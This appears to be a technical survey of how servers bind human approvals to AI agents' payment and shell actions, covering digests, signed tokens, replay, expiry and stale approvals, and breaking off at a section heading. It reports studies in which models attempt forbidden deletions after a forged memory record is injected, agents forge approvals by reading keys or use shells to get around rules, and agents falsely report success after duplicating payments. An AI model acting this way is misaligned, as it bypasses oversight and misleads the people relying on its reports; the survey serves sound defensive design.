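Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define a single way to write JSON data. The rules remove spaces between elements, sort the keys at every level, keep lists in their original order and write numbers as JavaScript does. Both lines above become:

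```
{"amount":4180,"currency":"EUR"}
```

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but ASU and other designs use it. It also leaves some decisions to the developer.

RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, a binary format that cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly. Rundgren and colleagues therefore tell developers to put numbers that do not suit this format, including sums of money, in strings. But their scheme leaves strings unchanged, so "4180.0" and "4180.00" still have different digests. The server has to use one format, such as two decimal places, when it prepares the intent.

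Encoding long account numbers as numeric values carries a more serious risk. Double-precision floating point cannot represent 9007199254740993 exactly, and many programs silently round it to 9007199254740992. If a server computed digests after rounding, two accounts whose numbers differ only in the last digit could share a digest, and an approval for one would match the other. Encoding account numbers as strings avoids this problem too.

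Names can also cause mismatches. An accented letter can be encoded as one character or as a plain letter followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. RFC 8785 does not convert them to a single form, which is another reason to put the supplier's identifier in the intent.

A program that both creates and checks a digest only has to be consistent with itself, but programs written in different languages can compute different digests from the same data. Python writes the number in the example as 4180.0, while JavaScript writes 4180. Kodathala and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose approval design, ADR 0030, uses Python's number format. Three of five sample numbers would have had a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch would block valid approvals, but it would not let a changed action through.

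The fields of the record also need an unambiguous encoding. The web hosting company Vercel publishes the AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents in JavaScript. According to the release note Vercel's *ai@7.0.36*, the toolkit used to compute its approval tags over several fields separated by line breaks, but a field could also contain a line break. A tool called "pay" with the call identifier "x, line break, y" therefore produced the same text as a tool called "pay, line break, x" with the identifier "y", and a tag for one was valid for the other. Vercel fixed this by encoding the fields as JSON, which distinguishes line breaks inside a field from the boundaries between fields.

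### Identifier, resubmission or token

After a person approves an action, the server has to link the model's execution request to that action. Designers do this in three ways.

In the pseudocode above, the model sends only an identifier and the server runs the action with the stored parameters, so nothing else the model writes affects the payment. The server can also cancel an approval by changing one database entry, but it has to keep the parameters until the action runs or the approval expires.

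Alternatively, the model sends the full parameters again, and the server compares their digest with the approved one. The server needs the full parameters to display them for approval, but once the person has decided, it can keep only the digest. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, works much like this. Each permit matches one exact operation and its arguments, and works only once, even if the tool then fails. However, language models do not reliably repeat themselves. If the payment had a reference field and the model first wrote "Invoice 731" and later "Inv. 731", the server would refuse the payment and the person would have to approve it again. Repeated requests for harmless changes may also teach people to approve without reading.

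ASU accepts an identifier with or without the parameters. If the agent includes parameters and their digest doesn't match, ASU refuses with the error "effect_mismatch" and runs nothing. The refusal could be a useful warning, because a model that has switched to account B may be following an injected instruction.

The last option is a signed token that carries the approval. The server that executes the action checks the signature and does not need access to the approval server's database, which helps when different companies run the two servers. The token can hold the parameters or only their digest. ASU's optional token holds the action's digest, the token's intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier. *Approval Laundering* (2026) also ties a person's approval to the action with an authenticated credential, which it calls an Approval Token.

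| | Identifier only | Parameters sent again | Self-contained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Full parameters and status | Digest and status | Identifiers of used tokens, if each may work only once |
| Revocation | Change the status | Change the status | Wait for expiry, or keep a list of cancelled tokens |
| Replay | Fails once the server marks the approval as used | Fails once the server marks the approval as used | Works until expiry unless the executing server records used tokens |
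| The model rewords a parameter | No effect | Refusal and a new approval | No effect if the server runs the token's own parameters; refusal if the token holds only a digest |

The identifier is usually the simplest choice for a company that runs both the approval server and the payment tool. Tokens mainly save storage, and much of that saving disappears once the payment server has to record which tokens it has accepted.

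### When a MAC is enough

A MAC is enough when the same server creates and checks the record, as in the pseudocode, or when several servers under the same control do so. As with macaroons, though, every machine that checks a record can also forge one. The AI SDK's optional approval tags work this way. According to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, every server that might handle a request needs the same secret, so an attacker who takes over one can create approvals that the others accept.

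Approvals need a public-key signature when the party checking them should not be able to create them. If the bank will verify the company's approvals itself, the company can give the bank a public key and keep the private key. The bank can then check the records and show them to a court or an auditor.

It also matters who signs. ASU's tokens carry the approval server's signature, which shows that the server issued the approval. If an employee denies having approved a payment, that signature does not settle the matter, because the company controls the server and could have created the record itself. For this reason ASU also has the person's phone sign, with a passkey, a private key that the phone keeps and uses after the person unlocks it. The phone signs a value that the server computes from the canonical form of several fields:

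c = SHA-256(canonical{tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})

Here, `tag` is a fixed label for this type of message, `digest` covers the action, and `approval_id` and `nonce` identify this approval. `grant_digest` covers any permission for similar future actions and is empty for an exact approval. Anyone with the person's public key can later check that the person's phone signed this value. The phone does not display the payment as part of signing, so the signature cannot prove what was on the screen.

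Signed approval records are rare. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten runtimes, the software packages that run agents, and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. Most stored an approval as an unsigned yes or no.

### How current frameworks hold a pending call

The same review measured whether anyone could change an action after its approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms where this could be measured, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. The results depended largely on where each framework stores the pending call and what it checks when the run resumes.

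OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the JavaScript version of the company's Agents SDK, describes how a run stops before a call that needs approval. The SDK returns the pending calls and a RunState object, which a program can save in a database before shutting down and load days later. The program can then mark the call as approved or rejected and continue the run without the model having to write the call again. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the Python version of the SDK, it rejected a resumed run whose arguments differed from the approved ones.

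The approval is still an unsigned value in the saved state. OpenAI's sample program writes the state to a local file, and an agent that could edit files on that machine might be able to mark its own call as approved. To handle upgrades during long waits, the guide recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed so that the old code can finish the run. The developer's tools need the same care, because if a new version of a payment function expected the amount in cents, 4,180 would become EUR 41.80 with no change to the approved parameters.

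LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar pause in software built on LangGraph, a framework for agents that run in steps. LangGraph saves the run's whole state, and the reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it or answer in the tool's place. According to Kodathala and colleagues, LangGraph then executes whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Anyone who can change that state can therefore replace account A with account B after the reviewer has looked at the call, and a plain "approve" will release the altered payment.

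LangChain also lets developers write a rule for which calls need review, such as payments above a limit. The software applies the rule again when the run resumes. LangChain warns that if the rule no longer requires review, the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection, and runs the tool. A company that raised its limit from EUR 4,000 to EUR 5,000 while invoice 731 was waiting could pay the invoice even though its reviewer had rejected it. Storing the rule's result with the pending call would prevent this.

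Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls tools, is closer to the identifier design. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, the system records the function and its arguments, then stops. The approver's software sends back only an execution identifier. Cloudflare then reruns the program, taking the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, and executes the approved call.

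The AI SDK, by contrast, usually keeps nothing on the server between requests. The user's browser holds the whole conversation, including pending calls and approvals, and sends it back with each request. Before a fix that Vercel's *ai@6.0.202* describes, a modified browser program could insert a call that looked approved, with any arguments, and the server would run it. The server now checks the arguments against the tool's schema and applies its approval policy again. AI SDK still warns that a forged approval with well-formed arguments can get past these checks unless the developer turns on the optional tags, which cover the tool's name, the call's identifier and its arguments. Forgery matters most when the person using the browser is not entitled to approve the call.

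### State that passes through an MCP client

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard many agents use to reach outside services, has a formal version of the same arrangement. In its current version, dated 28 July 2026, a server that needs an answer from the user ends the tool call with a question and can attach a string called requestState. The client, the program on the agent's side, collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer and an exact copy of the string. The server can put everything it needs to remember in that string and store nothing.

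The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects authorisation, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect it against changes, for example with a MAC, and reject it if the check fails. The page recommends that the protected string include the authenticated user, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request, such as a digest of its important parameters. It warns that these measures do not make the string single-use. A server that may accept the string only once must enforce that itself, so a payment server still has to store some data.

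MCP's Python toolkit applies most of this by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the toolkit encrypts the string in a way that also reveals changes. The string contains the issue time, an expiry ten minutes later, the method and target of the call, a digest of the arguments, the server's name and, if the user has logged in, their identity. The toolkit rejects the string if any of these fails to match. The default key is held only in the memory of one running program, so a restart invalidates every pending question, and a company with several servers has to give them a shared key.

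None of this protects the user's answer, because the client sends the word "accept" as ordinary data next to the protected string. A valid string shows that the server asked about this payment, but the client may have supplied the acceptance without asking the user. A payment server therefore needs separate evidence of the user's decision, such as a login on its own page or a passkey signature. MCP has a mode that sends the user to a web address for this purpose, and Kodathala and colleagues note that the specification already directs sensitive requests to that mode.

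## Checks when an approval is used

The `execute` function in the pseudocode above protects only the payments that go through it. An agent with the company's bank login can bypass it, and an agent that can read the server's key can write its own approval record. The checks inside the function provide little protection unless the company prevents both.

### No other route to the bank

In security engineering, complete mediation means that every access to a protected resource must pass the check. The accounts agent therefore must not have a bank password, a browser already logged in to the bank, a payroll tool that can make transfers, or a command line on the payment server, because each could let it bypass the check.

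A list of forbidden tools goes out of date whenever a new tool is added. Applying the rule at the bank is safer. If the bank accepts transfers only with the payment server's credential, a tool missing from the list still can't make a transfer without that credential.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a runtime for refunds, payments and database changes that follows this rule. As with CapSeal's broker, the model never holds a credential, and the executor that carries out its proposals accepts only tokens from the runtime. Chen's threat model excludes stolen credentials and a compromised executor, so a company that uses such a runtime has to deal with both by other means.

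In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a protected service never makes a change without valid authority, provided that every such change goes through the service. One of the counterexamples shows that a single write that bypasses the service breaks this guarantee.

### Who can read the key

If the approval server keeps its MAC key in a file and the agent can run commands under the same user account as the server, the agent can read the key and use it to forge approvals. For example, it can write a record that names employee-17 as the approver of a payment to account B and compute a valid tag for it, and the server's check will pass. Coding agents are often in this position because they run under the developer's account and can read whatever the developer can.

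*Approval Laundering* deals with part of this problem. A separate mediator process issues its approval tokens, and the protocol never sends the key back to the agent. However, the paper discloses that its pilot left a gap in how it stored the key on disk, and if the agent can open the key file, it can still get the key.

Companies have three common ways to keep the key away from the agent:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
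|---|---|---|
| Separate service account: the operating system lets only the approval server's account read the key | The agent's process cannot open the file | An agent that obtains administrator rights on the machine can read it |
| Secrets manager: a network service that gives the key to programs that prove their identity | No key file lies on the agent's machine, and the service can log each retrieval | An agent that runs under the server's identity can request the key too |
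| Hardware-backed key: a chip or device that computes signatures and never releases the key | Nobody can copy the key | Any program with permission to use the device can have it sign a false approval |

The separate account, preferably on a separate machine, matters most because the other two arrangements fail if the agent can pose as the approval server. Keeping the key in hardware still limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who controls the server can get false approvals signed during the break-in but cannot take the key and keep signing afterwards.

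### A token in the prompt

Some designs put the token in the model's instructions and tell the model that dangerous calls require one. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests how much this adds to a check outside the model. It first appeared in August, and a revision dated 20 October corrects several of its main results.

Leong's agent manages files and has a tool that deletes them. An attacker has planted a forged deletion order in the agent's memory. The system prompt contains a signed, expiring, limited-scope token and a rule that high-risk calls need it. The software that runs the tools separately checks for a valid token before each high-risk call.

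When the forged record was in context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The outside check refused every unauthorised call. For the three models that attempted deletions, between 97.5 and 98.2 per cent of authorised deletions went through.

Leong later made the tokens single-use. The software refused all 452 tokens resubmitted immediately after their first use. All of these tests ran in one process, so they don't cover two servers receiving the same token at the same moment, or a server that restarts and loses its list of used tokens.

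A larger test kept the tokens out of the model's sight altogether. It comprised 1,350 trials in a sandbox, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- In 750 trials the software received a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned memory record, and it rejected all of them.
- In the remaining trials the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope, and none succeeded. In 34 of these the path went through a symbolic link, and a check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.
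- In 42 trials, validly signed content from an attacker asked for a deletion that the token did permit. The deletion went ahead in 31.

Leong describes the sandbox results as a test that fixed rules work as written. They do not estimate how the system would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The study did not test stolen tokens, stolen keys, key rotation or races between the check and the deletion, and it comes with no code or data. Mediation can also fail easily. In the sandbox, Gemini three times called a code-execution tool that the software did not treat as high-risk. The sandbox returned a dummy result, but a real tool of that kind might have deleted the files.

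The main conclusion does not depend on the exact percentages. Software that rejects calls without a token will reject them however many times the model makes them, whereas the token in the prompt worked only as reliably as each model followed instructions. The 31 deletions are the more worrying figure for the accounts agent, because in those cases the token was genuine and the request was within its limits.

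### Single use

The simplest replay is a second call to `execute` with the identifier "ap-5c19". The server prevents it by changing the approval's status from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible database operation, which fails if the status is no longer "approved". If the server read and updated the status in separate operations, it could read "approved" for two simultaneous requests and make the payment twice.

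An agent can also get around single use by obtaining a new token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, the issuer treats this as a new request and creates a new token, and a second transfer goes through, although the user confirmed only one.

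Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain results. In 10,152 runs, the agents sent an equivalent request again 39.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement and 46 per cent after a timeout. A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for every repeat.

CapLease keeps one lasting record for each combination of action and user confirmation. A repeated request returns the existing record, whatever token or session the agent uses. An ordinary server ledger with the same records performed just as well, so the protection comes from the stored state and does not require a special token. The server also has to recognise when two differently worded calls request the same action. With general matching, it missed 13.9 per cent of equivalent calls, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9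 per cent.

In the invoice design, a repeated proposal triggers a new approval request, so the agent cannot reuse the old confirmation. But the approver may well agree a second time if the agent reports that the payment failed. CapLease would also treat the second confirmation as new authority, because the person did confirm twice. The server can catch the mistake by looking up earlier approvals for invoice 731 and refusing a new proposal while the outcome of the first payment is uncertain.

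### Expiry

The server should compare the expiry time with its own clock, since the agent could supply a false time. The comparison can still fail if a record is dated in the future. Leong's software rejected any memory record older than 300 seconds, but a record dated ten minutes ahead had a negative age, so it passed. Leong fixed this by rejecting any record dated more than five seconds ahead. Exploiting the error would have required the signing key or an authorised signer, but a server with a badly set clock could produce such a record by accident.

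Expiry should limit when a payment can start. If an approval expires at 10:15 and the server sent the transfer at 10:14 but has no answer yet, the server still has to find out what happened to the transfer. CapLease handles revocation the same way. If the revocation reaches the ledger before execution starts, nothing runs, and if it arrives later, the server finishes the attempt it has already begun.

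### When the facts change after approval

A short expiry leaves less time for the facts to change, but a colleague can still pay the invoice one minute after the approval. Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use error when a program checks a fact and relies on it later, after it may have changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and found a possible error of this kind in 56 of them.

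Suppose the morning goes as follows:

| Time | Event | Result if the server pays without checking again |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Employee-17 approves EUR 4,180.00 to account A, based on version 12 of the supplier's details | |
| 10:04 | The supplier moves to account C, and the ledger goes to version 13 | The money goes to an old account |
| 10:06 | A colleague pays the invoice by hand | The company pays twice |
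| 10:10 | The agent asks the server to execute the approval | |

At 10:10 the MAC is valid, the digest matches, the approval has not expired and nobody has used it. Only the preconditions fail, because the intent requires an unpaid invoice and version 12 of the supplier's details. The server should refuse. If the bank details alone had changed, it should instead prepare a new intent from the current ledger and ask for a new approval. It should not put account C into the approved intent, because nobody approved that account and a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud.

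Chen's runtime uses a digest in place of named preconditions. Before issuing a token, it computes a digest of the data the decision relied on and stores it in the token, along with the versions of the policy and contract. At execution the runtime computes the digest again, and any difference makes the token invalid. The runtime must then reassess the action or fall back on a safe default. For a large payment, the default is a draft for a person to approve.

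A digest of all the data covers facts that a developer forgot to name, if the runtime read them. But it also changes when irrelevant data changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is about to release. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, though only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. Likewise, correcting the supplier's telephone number would move the ledger to version 13 and block invoice 731. A precondition that compared only the account number would let the payment through, but it would miss a new note that the supplier is under investigation. For payments, requiring an unnecessary second approval is usually less harmful than missing a relevant change, unless it happens so often that people stop reading the requests.

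### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorisation. At the moment when a change takes effect, at least one complete justification must hold. It consists of:

- a live approval for exactly this change;
- current versions of the facts on which the approval depended;
- the completion of any earlier steps that it required;
- a match between the approved change and the request;
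- permission to use this route to the service.

A single approval must pass all the checks. Suppose the approval for version 12 of a payment is still live, and a manager approves version 13 but then withdraws that approval. If the server checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether any approval names the current version, both checks will pass even though no live approval covers version 13.

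Santos-Grueiro found 17 fixed security advisories in three agent products where an approval did not cover what the product executed. In five of them, something had changed since the approval. In OpenClaw, for example, someone could rewrite a script after a user approved it and before it ran.

He also tested whether models detect such changes themselves. In 36 runs for each model, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact while the agent was working. When the models were not notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the service notified them, these figures fell to one and zero. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because their tools could not reveal some of the silent changes. But a model that depends on being notified is a poor substitute for a check by the service, and the services that enforced the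 rule made no unauthorised changes.

The check and the change also have to happen as a single operation. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) added a check just before each action a browser agent took, which reduced the risk but left a short gap in which the page could still change. The pseudocode above has a similar gap, because a colleague could start a manual payment after it checks that the invoice is unpaid but before it marks the approval as used.

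The server can close this gap by checking the preconditions, changing the approval's status and marking the invoice as "payment in progress" in one database transaction, a group of steps that the database treats as a single step. The colleague's payment screen must block payment of any invoice marked this way, so complete mediation has to cover people as well as agents.

A shared transaction is harder to arrange when different companies or departments run the approval service and the ledger. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact change, and the ledger uses it up in the same transaction as its own write. However, a reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. If the reservation lasts two minutes and the manager cancels the approval at 10:09, the payment may still go ahead at 10:10.

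### No answer from the bank

The company's transaction does not cover what happens at the bank. Suppose the server marks the approval as used, sends the transfer and crashes before the bank answers. If it sends the transfer again after restarting, it may pay the invoice twice, but if it gives up because the approval is already used, the invoice may stay unpaid. Marking the approval as used only after the bank answers does not help, because a crash just before that step would leave the approval usable after the payment has been made.

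*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the account and paying again only if the transfer is missing does not always work. Suppose the server receives no answer. The request may never have reached the bank, or it may be in a queue and the bank will process it in an hour. Until then, the account looks the same in both cases. Any procedure that eventually pays in the first case must send a second request. If it does so within the hour, it will also send one in the second case, and the company will pay twice. Waiting longer solves the problem only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay.

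Li measured the effect in 25,930 runs on simulated services, with nine models and several kinds of failure. When the service had completed the action and only its response was lost, the stronger models almost always checked whether the action had gone through before retrying, and they duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 per cent of runs.

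Looking up whether an action went through can even do harm if it gives false confidence. Duplicates were less common for actions the agents could not look up (13 per cent) than for those they could (about 30 per cent). When they could not look, the stronger models usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could see what had really happened.

An idempotency key prevents most duplicates. It is a label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The bank carries out the first request it receives with a given key and answers any later one with the original result. This works whether the first request was lost, completed or delayed. When Li added keys to every service, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first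 attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

The payment server should therefore choose the key itself. The approval identifier is a good choice because it stays the same for every attempt at a payment and differs between payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. That key could change if a retry fell into the next block, and two intended payments with the same contents could share a key if they fell into the same block.

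With these changes, the server's code looks like this:

```
execute(id, session):
    in one database transaction:
        p = load(id)
        check_record(p, session)      # session, MAC, digest, expiry
        require preconditions_hold(p.intent)
        require change_status(id, "approved" -> "sending")
        mark_invoice(p.intent.invoice_id, "payment in progress")
    return send(id)

send(id):                             # also runs after a restart
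    p = load(id)
    require p.status == "sending"
    answer = bank.transfer(p.intent, idempotency_key = id)
    if answer is final:
        save_answer(id, answer)
        change_status(id, "sending" -> answer.outcome)
```

If the restarted server finds the status "sending", it may continue this payment with the same key but may not begin another. CapLease has an equivalent state called "prepared". Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted its processes at twelve points in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate payments or other duplicate effects when the receiving service respected the key. Duplicates occurred when the service ignored keys. The company's own records can limit how many times it starts a payment, but only the bank can ensure that repeated requests move the money only once.

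Banks and other services also stop recognising old keys. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that recognise a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If the payment server broke down on Friday evening and retried on Monday, a service with that limit would treat the request as a new payment.

For old requests, and for banks that do not support keys, the company has to reconcile its records with the bank's. The server can put "ap-5c19" in the transfer's reference field and search the bank statement for it. If the transfer appears, the server marks the invoice as paid. If it does not, the server should wait until the bank confirms that no such request is in progress, and a person may have to call the bank. Meanwhile the invoice stays marked as "payment in progress", which may delay the supplier's money but prevents a second payment.

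### Receipts

An agent's own account of what happened is unreliable. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90 per cent of runs in which they had duplicated an action. A company that wants a reliable account needs a receipt, which is a signed record of the outcome made by the software that handled the payment.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format for such receipts. SCITT is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The document is one person's draft, not a standard, and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

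In Mih's format, the software signs a record of each action, called a capsule, and can register it in a public or shared log that only accepts additions. The format also requires a capsule for each refusal, because a log of only successful payments could not show that the checks had ever stopped anything. One field records whether a person or an automatic policy made the decision, and a separate field may be true only if a person acted.

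The capsule gives the state of the effect as one of five values:

| Status | Meaning for invoice 731 |
|---|---|
| Planned | The server intends to send the transfer but has not done so |
| Dispatched | The server has sent the transfer and has no answer |
| Confirmed | The bank has answered, and the capsule contains a digest of the answer |
| Failed | The attempt ended in a reported failure |
| Reverted | Somebody has undone the transfer |

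After the crash in the example, the capsule can only have the status "dispatched". Anyone who checks a capsule must reject the status "confirmed" if the digest of the answer is missing. The capsule shows whether the checking software carried out the action itself or only repeated another program's report. If the bank returns the money a week later because account A has closed, the company adds a separate signed statement and leaves the original capsule unchanged.

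The signature on a capsule shows which key signed the statement, and registration in an independent log is evidence that the statement existed when the log accepted it. Neither proves that the money arrived. A dishonest company could invent an answer from the bank, compute its digest and sign the result, and the capsule would pass the check. An auditor would need the bank's signature on the answer, or a statement obtained directly from the bank. Even a genuine answer may mean only that the bank has accepted the transfer for processing.

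## Effects that the approved parameters do not describe

Before the server runs an action, the `execute` function checks that the parameters, such as the account, the amount or the text of a command, match what a person approved. The action's effects are what it changes in the world, and they can include changes that the parameters don't describe, even when every check passes and nobody is attacking the system.

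When someone runs `git commit`, the version-control program Git normally saves only the changes that person has selected. But a project can have a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and some teams use one to select every changed file. Suppose a developer in such a project approves exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, where "wip" is a label. The agent runs the command unchanged, so its digest matches the approved one, but the commit also includes a file of rough notes that the developer had meant to leave out.

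### The Approval Token experiment

In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft dated 22 September 2026, Yang Wang of Fudan University measured how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets an action go beyond its approval. Each scenario had a fixed permission, an ordinary task and a marked resource that only an action outside the permission should touch. No scenario included an attacker or injected text, but Wang planted the conditions that made the failure possible, such as a hook. Wang ran each scenario 20 times and excluded one failed run from each of two scenarios.

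Wang then tested the draft's Approval Token, a MAC over seven fields:

token = HMAC(k, principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

The principal is the person who gave the permission, and the scope is the permission's text. Before each call, a checking program recomputes the tag from the call's fields and rejects the call if no stored token matches. Some permissions approve in advance any command that fits a pattern. No exact command exists when the user grants such a permission, so the arguments field holds a digest of the pattern instead.

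The rates below are the share of runs in which the action went beyond the permission:

| Class | What happened | Runs | Without token | With token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A sub-agent used the main agent's approval | 19 | 0.947 | 0.000 |
| Temporal | A session used an approval from an earlier session | 20 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Argument | The approved commit included an unselected file | 20 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
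| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the permission did not name | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tool, different tool | The agent tried to use a tool that nobody had approved | 19 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tool, same name | The approved command name led to a different program | 20 | 1.000 | Not tested |

A further class, on whether the description shown to the user names the affected file, did not change with the token.

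Wang got the figures with the token by replaying the logs of 118 runs through the checking program, then compared each run's outcome before and after. McNemar's exact test, used for this comparison, counts only the runs whose outcome changed. All 18 delegation failures disappeared, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or about 0.000008. One argument failure disappeared, which gives p = 2 × 1/2 = 1. The small p-value for delegation adds little to the raw count, because the token can only refuse calls, so all changes had to be in the same direction.

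The argument runs show why matching the command's text did not help. In nine runs Claude Code allowed the approved command, and the commit included the extra file. In ten others the model tried a narrower, more careful commit, for example of one named file, and Claude Code refused it because the text differed from the approved command. The token prevented only one failure, in a run where the model had added a harmless second command after the commit. Claude Code allowed the addition, but the token's stricter comparison did not. In a live run with the token, the checking program refused five of the model's six commands and allowed the approved commit, which again included the extra file.

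### Recorded fields and effects

Wang's explanation separates two kinds of failure. Let G be the grant, c a later call, and D_G(c) the statement that the call's recorded fields fall within the grant. Let σ be the state of the machine, including its hooks and settings. E(c, σ) is everything the call does in that state, including through other programs that it starts, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant allows. An approval fails in Wang's sense if the software runs c without asking again and at least one of these holds:

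not D_G(c), or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)

In the delegation runs, the sub-agent's recorded identifier differed from the one in the grant, so a program that compared identifiers could refuse the call. In the scope runs and nearly all the failed argument runs, every field matched and only the effect differed. The effect depends on σ, which is not among the token's seven fields, so a stricter comparison of those fields could not have caught the problem.

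In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. Suppose an agent proposes the same commit in two projects, and the commit hook is harmless in one and harmful in the other. A policy that sees only the command must allow it with the same probability, p, in both. The policy is correct with probability p in the harmless project and 1 − p in the harmful one, so no value of p makes it always correct in both. Randomness or a better model does not help unless the policy also receives information about the projects.

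Wang's rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The draft has one author, had not been sent for peer review, and covers one product with one model. Wang built the environments and wrote the policy on what each permission allowed, without asking developers what they understood each one to cover. Many developers would probably expect a test command to read files in the project. Every run in the main study loaded a summary of an earlier session, so the runs were not fully independent.

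Claude Code's lasting permissions do not record a session, so Wang tested reuse in another session by supplying an invented earlier one. The test shows that the program refuses when the sessions do not match, but it does not reproduce a real approval from one session being used in the next. A user who chooses "always allow" may also want the permission to carry over.

Only 11 live runs have surviving logs. The token stopped the failure in all six that tested delegation and reuse in another session, but none of those agents finished its task, so how much the token hinders legitimate work is unknown. The agent's user account could also read the file that held the token's key.

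Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined 11 runs in public software projects that nobody had altered for the study. They compared the approval records with what happened, using six broad kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network. In 10 runs, the record omitted at least one kind of effect that occurred. Most of the omitted effects were ordinary, such as a package installer writing files, so the finding shows that records are incomplete, not that the omissions caused harm.

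### Why a transfer binds better than a command

A bank transfer has only a few fields, and the bank defines them, so no script in the agent's workspace can change the meaning of "pay EUR 4,180.00 to account A". The transfer may still have effects that the fields don't describe, such as a fee, but these effects are few and known to the bank. A payment tool could add fields for who pays the fee and the minimum amount the supplier must receive.

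A shell command is text that the operating system runs as a small program. It can start other programs, which may read scripts and settings that the command does not mention. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and compile a program again. In one project it deletes only files that the compiler can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A project file defines what "clean" does, so an approver who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

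In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this problem repeatedly in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 reports, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect. In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a rule that applied only to the product's built-in tools. The reports come from people who complained or published a flaw, so they show how these failures happen but not how common they are.

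A company can restore its files from a copy after a bad command if the effects stayed on its own machines, but it may never recover money that the bank has transferred.

### Narrow typed tools

A typed tool performs one operation and accepts only named fields of fixed types. A company could replace `git commit` with a tool that takes a list of files and fails if the commit would contain any others. The hook could still run, but an extra file would cause an error before the commit took effect.

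A developer can also attach a description of its effects to each tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classifies each tool as pure, read, write or destructive. A pure tool only computes a result. The description also lists the resources that the tool reads and writes. For example, the description of a tool that updates a calendar event lists that event as both read and written. If the software does not yet know which event the call will name, it must assume that the call could affect any event.

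*AID-Guard* (2026) is stricter and requires each permitted operation to have a registered contract that describes its request format and effects. The server must be able to match a request to the approved effects in exactly one way. Every value that matters for security must either be a constant the user approved or come from a source the server can verify. The system's maintainers write the contracts, so the user can approve a particular effect without defining what "refund" or "transfer" means.

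The contracts that declare a tool's effects can still be wrong. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) describes software that compares a tool's actual results with its declared effects and ignores any undeclared ones when it decides what the agent may do next. This prevents a false result from justifying a later call, but it does not reverse a money transfer or an email that the tool has already sent. The paper therefore recommends an additional control before irreversible actions, such as a dry run, a sandbox or confirmation by a person.

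Typed tools suit an accounts agent, which needs only a few operations. They suit a coding agent less well, because programmers constantly run new scripts and programs. If the developer keeps a general shell available for those cases, the agent can also use it to get around the typed tools.

### Pinned environments

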